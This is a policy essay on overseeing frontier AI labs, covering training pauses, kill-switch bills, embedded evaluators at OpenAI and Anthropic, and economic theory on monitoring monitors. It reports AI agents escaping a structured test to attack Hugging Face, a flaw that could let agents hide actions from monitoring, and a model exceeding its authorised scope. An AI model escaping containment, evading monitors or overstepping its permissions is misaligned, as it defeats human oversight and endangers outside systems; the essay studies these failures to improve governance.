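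| Anthropic, autumn | The start of training for new frontier models, for six weeks | Apparently, work on existing models | Anthropic's own decision |

OpenAI's two-week pause in August came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and early evidence emerged about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Axios reported the pause at the time. The broader September pause followed the chatbot incident.

Before resuming training offline, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences and resumed on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The restart covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of OpenAI's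 frontier models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

OpenAI's attack on its own defences was a serious test, and better than a promise to be careful. But OpenAI set the condition for restarting, judged whether it had met that condition, and told the public three weeks later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. At Fort Detrick, by contrast, the CDC visited before it allowed full operations.

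Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, describes a cancellation, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. In November, OpenAI said it was holding the model back until it could meet the company's safety standards. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he designated. Cancelling a release does not stop staff from using a model, so a sealed facility needs separate rules for release and internal use.

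Anthropic described its summer halts in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to InfoCom, the company later said it had delayed training new frontier models independently of any security incidents.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to stop in circumstances it set out in advance. In an earlier version of its safety policy, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, the company warned that compliance might require research breakthroughs to show that a model was safe. It took this to imply a commitment to pause if its models' abilities advanced faster than the evidence that they were safe. Other companies made similar promises, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies shared.

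The promise already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious company was overtaking it. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for the change. If the most careful company stops while others continue, the least careful may build the most powerful model. It is also more honest for a company to withdraw a promise it does not expect to keep before that promise is tested. But under the new rule, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when its staff will be under the most pressure to overlook a problem.

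A written rule also doesn't guarantee that work will stop. OpenAI let some work on GPT-6 Astra continue despite signs that its own rules required a halt. Anthropic halted tests and training in the summer of 2026 even though it had already dropped the pledge. A pledge is still useful because staff and outsiders can hold the company to it. It would be more useful if someone outside the company's management decided whether the pledge's conditions had been met.

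### What governments can stop

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the company withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can also close the matter by accepting a company's binding commitments to reduce the risk.

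These powers mainly concern models on the European market. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could probably force a company to withdraw a dangerous model from European customers. Its power to halt a training run in Iowa is much less clear, and it has no authority over a purely military site.

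The United States has no comparable law in force, but members of Congress have proposed one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and the department would check that it had obeyed.

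The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill would do little about a sealed facility. It covers only companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The department could change these definitions by rule, which might bring in some internal models. But the secretary could act only after an incident, and incidents during structured testing do not count.

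Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had escaped, but the bill would still have to cover the model. The bill also doesn't specify what a company must show before it can restart, although it allows the company to appeal.

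Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office in January. Otherwise, supporters will have to introduce it again.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply earlier. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That could cover a training run before anyone was hurt. But like the NRC at Davis-Besse, the secretary would have to decide with incomplete evidence and despite the company's assurances. In September, President Trump publicly rejected calls for slower development, so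 his administration seems unlikely to use this power readily.

### Does a lone pause only help rivals?

In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, argues that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind because "China's not going to stop". Companies make the same argument about each other. According to InfoCom, OpenAI claims that it lost ground because of its autumn pause and made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

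The argument is weak against short halts. A company that is six months ahead and pauses for eleven days loses about 6% of its lead. The pause may even save time, because a second attack like the one on Hugging Face could lead to a much longer stop. Fixing a flaw in one laboratory's defences also makes its models less likely to escape, whether or not rivals pause. Guthrie himself supports a kill switch for dangerous systems, although he opposes a moratorium.

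The argument is much stronger against one company pausing for a long time while scientists look for a way to prove that advanced models are safe. A rival could catch up, build the dangerous model anyway and take fewer precautions. Hastings-Woodhouse's government project would remove competition between American companies, but not competition with China. She therefore wants a national laboratory to develop ways to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement to slow down. Its staff could work outside the sealed project, with lighter security clearances, and cooperate with other countries.

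By 1 December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared standards among companies. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. Pausing would then put a company at less of a disadvantage, because rivals would have to stop at the same point. But the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. The limits would depend partly on how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

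## What can outsiders see, and what can they do when they disagree?

When OpenAI and Anthropic ended their 2026 pauses, outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word that it was safe to resume. A company can offer better evidence by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access to its staff, systems or records. Both companies promised in September 2026 to do so.

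The value of such an evaluator depends on what she can see, who pays her, whom she may interview, what she may publish, and what she may stop. Suppose she is working at the sealed facility during the three-month training run, and the safety tests would miss a dangerous ability. If she reads only the manager's summary, she probably won't notice. If the manager pays her, she has a reason to soften her criticism. An engineer might know why the team left out a crucial test, but the evaluator will learn this only if the two are allowed to talk. If she can't publish, nobody outside will know that she objected. If she can publish but can't stop the run, it may be over before anyone reads her report.

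### Six days inside OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behavior. METR took no payment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three people did the work, two from METR and one from another non-profit. They were initially given two days on site, which was eventually extended to six, for a combined 18 working days.

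The reviewers had too little time to read the material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms come from the reviewers.

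The review still gave the public a much better picture of the attack. METR reported, for instance, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. But the review covered only 7 to 13 July, which left out the first sightings in late May, the advice on 27 June not to stop the test, and the slow halt on 19 July. The public still depends on OpenAI's report for those decisions, so the reviewers investigated the agents much more thoroughly than they investigated the managers.

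METR had already tried a broader approach. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies had to approve any private information that went into the public version.

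METR designed this exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything. That would suit a sealed facility, whose models might never be released. The companies' right of approval is the weak point, because readers cannot tell how much is missing unless METR is allowed to tell them.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models, and speak directly to staff. Their job includes checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

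This broad access would let the evaluators examine managers as well as models. However, Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It did not announce that the evaluators could stop its work.

Anthropic paying its own evaluator is a more obvious problem. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion, that would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but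 the team doing the evaluations might not feel that it could.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. Nothing suggests that Accenture's fee depends on what it finds. The condition about other business is harder to meet, because Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Accenture could therefore lose customers by issuing a damaging report on Claude.

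Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funding. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will work with other AI developers. An evaluator with staff in several laboratories might recognise the patterns that the UN panel fears no single organisation sees, but it would need strict rules to keep one client's secrets from another.

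### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research explained why this mattered in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators had usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, which could not have caught the Hugging Face problem because that problem arose much earlier. Apollo also argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers everything staff do with the model.

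OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 on site for the Hugging Face review. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

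METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will see at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, but may not publish results about such models. Under the same rule, outside assessors at a sealed facility where every model is internal could not publish any results about the models.

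Goodfire, which analyses the computations inside AI models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter thezvi that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Who pays them | Whom they may interview | What they may publish | What they may stop |
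|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, after the Hugging Face attack | Evidence about agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July | METR took no payment | Tomek Korbak was their main contact | A public report | Nothing |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Training and decisions, with access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic | Employees, directly | Incidents and benefits and risks, under rules still to be settled | No announced power |
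| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, training data and monitoring records | Unclear | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redactions | No announced power |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of one model, with its training and monitoring records | METR says it takes no AI company's money | No interviews listed | Findings, after redactions | No announced power |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | No fee, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | A report on released models only, after redactions | No announced power |
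| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems during training | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some of what it learns | No announced power |

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

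That last rule would deter the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. The night-shift engineer worried about the training run would have to accept that her employer would know she had contacted the evaluator. She might well decide to say nothing, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers only weeks earlier in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders.

The three dismissed researchers consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it. All three have a dispute with the company, but the published terms largely support them on this point. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, whereas Accenture is supposed to test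 whether Anthropic follows its own.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can obtain formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

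The point about standards is fair, since Anthropic makes it too. OpenAI also has good reason to be cautious, because each person with full access could leak something. But neither point explains why, two months earlier, Altman promised access comparable to an employee's. If OpenAI had since decided that such access was too risky, it could have announced the change and explained why. Instead, it presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

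Some of the terms are still worth copying. Apollo may tell readers when a redaction weakens its evidence. It cannot publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can judge roughly how far to trust them.

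If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also get the unredacted report, which is an improvement because it will no longer rely only on what management gives it. But the committee still has to act on the report, and a follow-up assessment with broader access is not planned until early 2027.

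### What companies have promised and what Illinois requires

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory that gives its outside auditor a narrow task and four days to do it risks criticism but no penalty. ITPro reported OpenAI's claim that its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, and the claim may well be correct. If so, a signatory can honour the accord without letting anyone check whether it follows its own safety rules.

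Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. A legally required audit is harder to cancel than a pilot, but several major models could appear between audits. A state law would probably not help much at a classified federal site.

Both the accord and the law leave room for disagreement over what counts as a serious audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers a way to settle this with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At each higher level, they see more and assume less. Level 4 means continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

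The difference would have mattered at Barings. An auditor who trusted Leeson's records could have confirmed that his accounts were consistent, because Leeson had made them so, but an auditor who assumed the records might be false would have compared them with the exchange's own figures.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest levels would require methods that nobody has developed yet. OpenAI's pilots are probably closest to level 1, since they are short and the company influences their scope and who is interviewed. A scale like this would at least stop a company from describing both a week of testing and a year of unrestricted access as "independently assessed".

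A higher level would not give the auditor any power, though. Even if she were certain that the training run was dangerous, she could only write that down.

### From evaluator to supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI companies need an outside supervisor working in each laboratory, with an employee's access, independent funding and the authority to halt certain actions. They consider Anthropic's plan a good step, but it provides only the access. They see an evaluator without that funding and authority as an auditor, who reports after the training run.

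They would pay the supervisors from a pooled fund that all participating companies contribute to and an independent body distributes, so that no company pays the people examining it. They suggest testing any such arrangement by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays her pension.

The supervisor's powers would escalate from asking a question to issuing a warning to giving an order. In the example, she might ask the manager on Monday why the tests leave out the dangerous ability. If the answer didn't satisfy her, she would go to a named senior person, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Knowing this, the manager would have a reason to take her question seriously.

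The supervisor's strongest power would be to stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting autonomous agents work outside an isolated environment. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The company could appeal quickly. The supervisor would also have to record her decisions not to act, because Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most familiar failure in banking is that supervisors don't use the powers they have.

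Supervision could begin as a contract, without a new law. In the nineteenth century, long before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread about them and suspended or expelled those that failed. But a company ordered to abandon years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. The proposal therefore calls for investors, insurers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and eventually for a law. The stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to join would not fall behind.

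A supervisor also needs enough time to understand what she is judging. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each company to publish two durations for every new generation of model. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance.

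Suppose a company trains a new model every 45 days and its one review team needs 60 days for each. The team finishes reviewing the first model on day 105, 60 days after its training ended, and the fourth on day 285, 105 days after its training ended. By then the company has trained six models and begun the seventh. The paper calls this backlog of unanswered questions "review debt".

The paper acknowledges that the ratio between the two numbers does not measure safety, because a long review can be poor and a short one excellent. Companies would also be tempted to start the building clock late or leave difficult questions out of the review. The supervisor would therefore keep both clocks, and each company would state in advance what reviewers must finish before its next big step. This last requirement matters more than the numbers. In the example, the company could have promised not to train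 a third model until the review of the first was complete, which would have delayed the training by 15 days.

Publishing the two numbers takes little effort, reveals little to competitors and needs nobody's permission, so it seems a sensible place to start. The broader proposal is untested, and its four authors concede that their theory cannot show that the measures would work. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

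### The supervisors at Credit Suisse

This proposal is modeled mainly on bank supervision, and Credit Suisse is a hard test of that model. After years of scandals and losses, the bank lost its customers' confidence. In March 2023, the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS, a rival, over a single weekend.

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, says it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that required action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It reprimanded the bank, opened enforcement cases and ordered changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that FINMA had broad powers and used many of them, but never took the most severe measures available to it.

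FINMA's independence and access were therefore not enough. It inspected the bank more than 20 times a year on average, which gave it plenty of information, and the bank did not choose the inspectors. Afterwards FINMA asked for the power to impose fines and for rules that would make senior managers personally responsible for failures in their areas. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on the bank's management, but it also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017.

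The regulator's explanation is self-serving, since it implies that better laws would have solved the problem, but it is plausible that the regulator lacked sanctions between issuing critical findings and withdrawing a licence. A bank can treat its 200th critical finding like the first 199 if nothing happens to the people responsible. Withdrawing a big bank's licence could cause the panic the regulator wants to prevent, so everyone knows the regulator will hesitate.

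An AI supervisor could use her strongest power, halting a training run, much more readily than a banking regulator can use its own. A week's halt is expensive, but the company survives and can resume. She would lose this advantage if the only possible stop were permanent, or if a company owed so much money that a short delay could ruin it. Her smaller powers also need consequences. For example, a company that leaves a serious finding unresolved after 30 days could lose the right to begin new training runs until it has dealt with the finding.

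### Inspecting secret weapons plants

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. If enemies could agree to that, a government should be able to find a few trustworthy people to inspect its own laboratory, even one whose manager considers it too secret for outsiders.

The United States has had an outside board check safety at its nuclear weapons plants for decades. The Department of Energy used to run these plants and judge their safety with almost no outside oversight. In 1988, after a series of safety problems, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Congress funds the board directly, so the department cannot cut the board's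 budget.

The board's staff have security clearances, and some of them work permanently at the most important sites. By law, they can enter the facilities, read records and question people. They also publish regular reports on what they find, leaving out classified information such as how to make a weapon. People who live near a plant can learn from these reports that, for example, its ventilation system is faulty.

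The board cannot give orders. When it finds a serious problem, it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, who has 45 days to publicly accept or reject it. If the Secretary accepts, the department normally has another 90 days to produce a plan. The board also informs the President if the danger is imminent or severe.

The board can achieve a good deal without that power. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer on a plant to treat radioactive waste at Hanford in Washington State, was removed from the project after raising technical concerns. He wrote to the board, whose investigators interviewed dozens of witnesses. In June 2011 the board concluded that the project's safety culture discouraged dissent. The department disputed some of the findings but accepted the recommendation. In 2012 the department halted construction on a major part of the plant because of unresolved technical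 problems.

Tamosaitis could go to cleared outsiders who understood his work and could make the department answer in public, but they could not protect his career. The contractor that employed him let him go in 2013 and later paid $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit.

The department has also resisted the board. In May 2018 it issued an order that narrowed the board's access, allowing officials to withhold documents about decisions they were still discussing and excluding some less hazardous facilities. Congress changed the law in December 2019 to confirm the board's right of access. In 2025, vacancies left the board without the three members it needs for a quorum, which shows that a government can also weaken its inspectors by not appointing any.

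A sealed AI facility could copy most of this design. Congress could pay for a small group of AI and safety experts, clear them before work begins, and station two or three of them at the site, where they would use computers that never leave the building. The manager could ask for redactions in their public reports, but a cleared official who does not work for her should decide which are justified. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful rule that secrecy may cover the contents of a record but never its existence. The public could then learn that the inspectors had objected to a training run and that the manager had overruled them, even if the reasons stayed secret for years.

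The board's timetable would be too slow for AI. If the Secretary takes all 45 days to answer and the department takes 90 more to write a plan, the plan will arrive six weeks after the three-month training run ends. Inspectors at an AI site would need at least the power to halt a run for a few days while a higher body decides. That body should also have a deadline, and the run should stay halted if the body misses it.

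## Who checks the checker?

Inspectors who can halt a training run may become careless, or too friendly with the manager they inspect. Somebody should therefore check them, but that person may fail in the same ways. The chain of checkers never ends unless one of them can be trusted without a checker, for a reason that does not apply to everyone below her.

The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem when he asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), contrasts Juvenal's question with Plato's *Republic*, where a character finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz notes that the supply of guardians is usually finite. One guardian can watch several others, but they eventually run out of time.

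### Ways to end the chain

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed using money to end the chain of checkers. When several people load a truck together, it is hard to tell who is slacking, so the team needs a monitor. If the monitor keeps whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, he loses money each time he overlooks a slacker, and therefore needs nobody to monitor him.

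*A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, finds that giving the supervisor the leftover profit would be the simple solution if he did not mind risk. A supervisor who does mind risk needs some insurance against bad luck, which weakens his incentive.

The solution also works poorly for AI, because most of the harm to outsiders does not reduce the leftover profit. The owners of an AI company gain if a dangerous training run succeeds, but they cannot lose more than the company is worth, however much damage an escaped model does. They would therefore watch more closely for wasted chips than for a catastrophe.

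Hurwicz also considers whether good rules might enforce themselves. Economists call an arrangement a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and some conclude that such an arrangement needs no enforcement. Hurwicz replies that this accounts only for moves the rules allow. For example, a reviewer who can't gain from any permitted move may still gain by signing off a file she hasn't read.

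He is still fairly optimistic, because many rules work in practice. Some need no guard, like the spikes at a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. A sealed facility's narrow outgoing data line is similar, though somebody has to maintain it. He considers "intervenors" more important. These are people with both the integrity and the power to correct the guardians below them, and he thinks they are rare but real. He adds that elective office can help even without them. Voters can remove an official who fails to protect them, but voters outside a sealed facility would first have to learn of the failure.

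### Why a checker who finds nothing stops looking

If every research team at the facility behaves perfectly, a reviewer who reads every file and one who reads none will submit identical reports. Reading takes effort, so a reviewer has a reason to stop, and once she stops, the teams have less reason to behave. Even a conscientious reviewer may become discouraged after two years without finding a problem, because she cannot tell whether the files are clean or she is bad at her job.

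*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010; later version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) offers a solution. Ann owns a restaurant and has no time to check the till herself, so she pays Bob to compare the cash in it with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he won't count either.

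So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count.

Rahman's formal version has an owner, a worker and a monitor, and checking takes effort that the monitor values at one unit of pay. Suppose the owner secretly tells the worker to slack one day in twenty. He pays the monitor 20 units for correctly reporting slacking and about 1.05 for correctly reporting work. A monitor who checks is always right and earns 2 units a day on average, or 1 after subtracting her effort. A monitor who skips the check and always gives the same answer also averages 1, whichever answer she picks. Raising both payments even slightly makes checking the better choice.

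The paper also argues that the owner doesn't need a second monitor to watch the first, which ends the regress. If some test could reveal the first monitor's cheating, the owner can use that test to make the cheating unprofitable. If no test could ever reveal it, her reports must be just as informative as an honest monitor's, whatever the worker does. The owner could still use them to catch a slacking worker, so he has no need to stop her cheating.

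This elegant argument assumes that the owner can stage every kind of misbehaviour the monitor might have to catch. Ann knows what a missing banknote looks like, but nobody at an AI facility has a complete list of the ways a model could be dangerous.

Rahman also objects to Alchian and Demsetz's solution, which is to let the monitor keep the leftover profit. The workers' pay then reduces his profit, so if only he can see how well they worked, he can save money by reporting that they did badly.

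### What a reviewer's reward would have to be

In a seeded test, the facility plants a fault in a file to see whether the reviewer finds it. Suppose a careful check takes her 1 unit of effort and finds 80% of seeded faults, and 5% of her files contain one. If she earns a reward worth R units of effort for each fault she finds, a careful check earns her 0.05 × 0.8 × R, or 0.04R, on average. This makes up for her effort only if R is at least 25. If only 1% of files contained a seeded fault, R would have to be at least 125.

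The reward could be money, a promotion or a renewed contract. She should have to describe the fault to earn the reward. Otherwise, with a reward of 25, she could collect an average of 1.25 units per file by flagging every file without reading any.

Seeded tests also help identify weak reviewers, but slowly. If a reviewer gets 200 proposals a year and 5% are tests, she gets ten tests. A weak reviewer who misses 30% of faults will find all ten only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), but a good one who misses 10% will do so only 35% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would usually fail the good reviewer too. If the facility allowed one miss, the good reviewer would pass 74% of the time and the weak one 15%. One year's tests can therefore raise suspicion about a reviewer, but they aren't enough to justify dismissing her.

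### Planting a fault in an AI facility

The internal auditors could write a fictitious request for a training run whose safety plan doesn't cover hacking, even though the model would have the tools for it. The reviewer should object. The request is harmless because no team is waiting to carry it out, and the auditors withdraw it once she has given her opinion. To test the night shift, they could show the engineer on duty a made-up alert about an outside connection and time how long she takes to order a halt. Staff would have to treat every alert as real until an auditor told them otherwise, because otherwise somebody would eventually dismiss a real one as a drill.

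Other organisations routinely run tests like this. Rahman describes how US airport security adds images of bombs to the screens that inspectors watch, and how police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who hands them in. In 2015 the press reported that undercover testers had got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

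Somebody also has to check the auditors who plant the faults, but that is a much smaller job. Before each round, the auditors could give a sealed list of the faults to a body outside the facility. Afterwards, that body would open the list and count how many the reviewer found. This requires no expertise in AI, although an expert should occasionally check whether the faults were too easy to find.

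The main limitation is that somebody must first think of each fault. A reviewer might find 95% of seeded faults and still miss a danger that neither she nor the auditors imagined. She may also learn the auditors' habits and look for their faults instead of real ones. Basing tests on real incidents at other laboratories would help with that, but not with dangers that have never occurred. Rahman notes that a test need not involve real misbehaviour, since the owner could have the worker change the colour of his socks. An odd sentence in an appendix would show whether the reviewer read that page, but not whether she understood it.

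### How two links can defeat a chain

A chain of checkers depends on each one reporting honestly about the one below. Tirole (1985) argues in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and communication within a hierarchy.

Suppose the reviewer finds a flaw that would halt the training run. The manager would lose 100 units from the halt, and the reviewer would earn 25 for reporting the flaw. Both are better off if the reviewer keeps quiet in return for a favour worth more than 25 to the reviewer and less than 100 to the manager. At a laboratory, the favour would rarely be cash, but it might be a good reference or a place on the most interesting project. To prevent the deal, the organisation has to reward the reviewer with more than 100 for reporting the flaw or make such favours harder to give.

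*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals made before any checking, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to check at all. This kind of collusion seems harder to prove, because the supervisor never has to hide a finding. Bac and Kucuksenel show that under some conditions the organisation can ignore it when designing the supervisor's contract.

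Seeded tests make it riskier for a reviewer to agree not to look, since the reviewer will miss the seeded faults too. But they work only if the manager doesn't know which requests are fictitious. Rahman concedes that his contract fails if the worker tells the monitor about the owner's secret instructions. A manager who knew about the tests could likewise tip off a friendly reviewer.

### Enron's auditor and the board that inspects auditors

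Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own internal checkers, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business.

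The large accounting firms already reviewed each other's work. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report around the time of Enron's collapse. Critics pointed out that no large firm had ever failed one of these reviews. A firm that gave a competitor a failing review could expect one in return.

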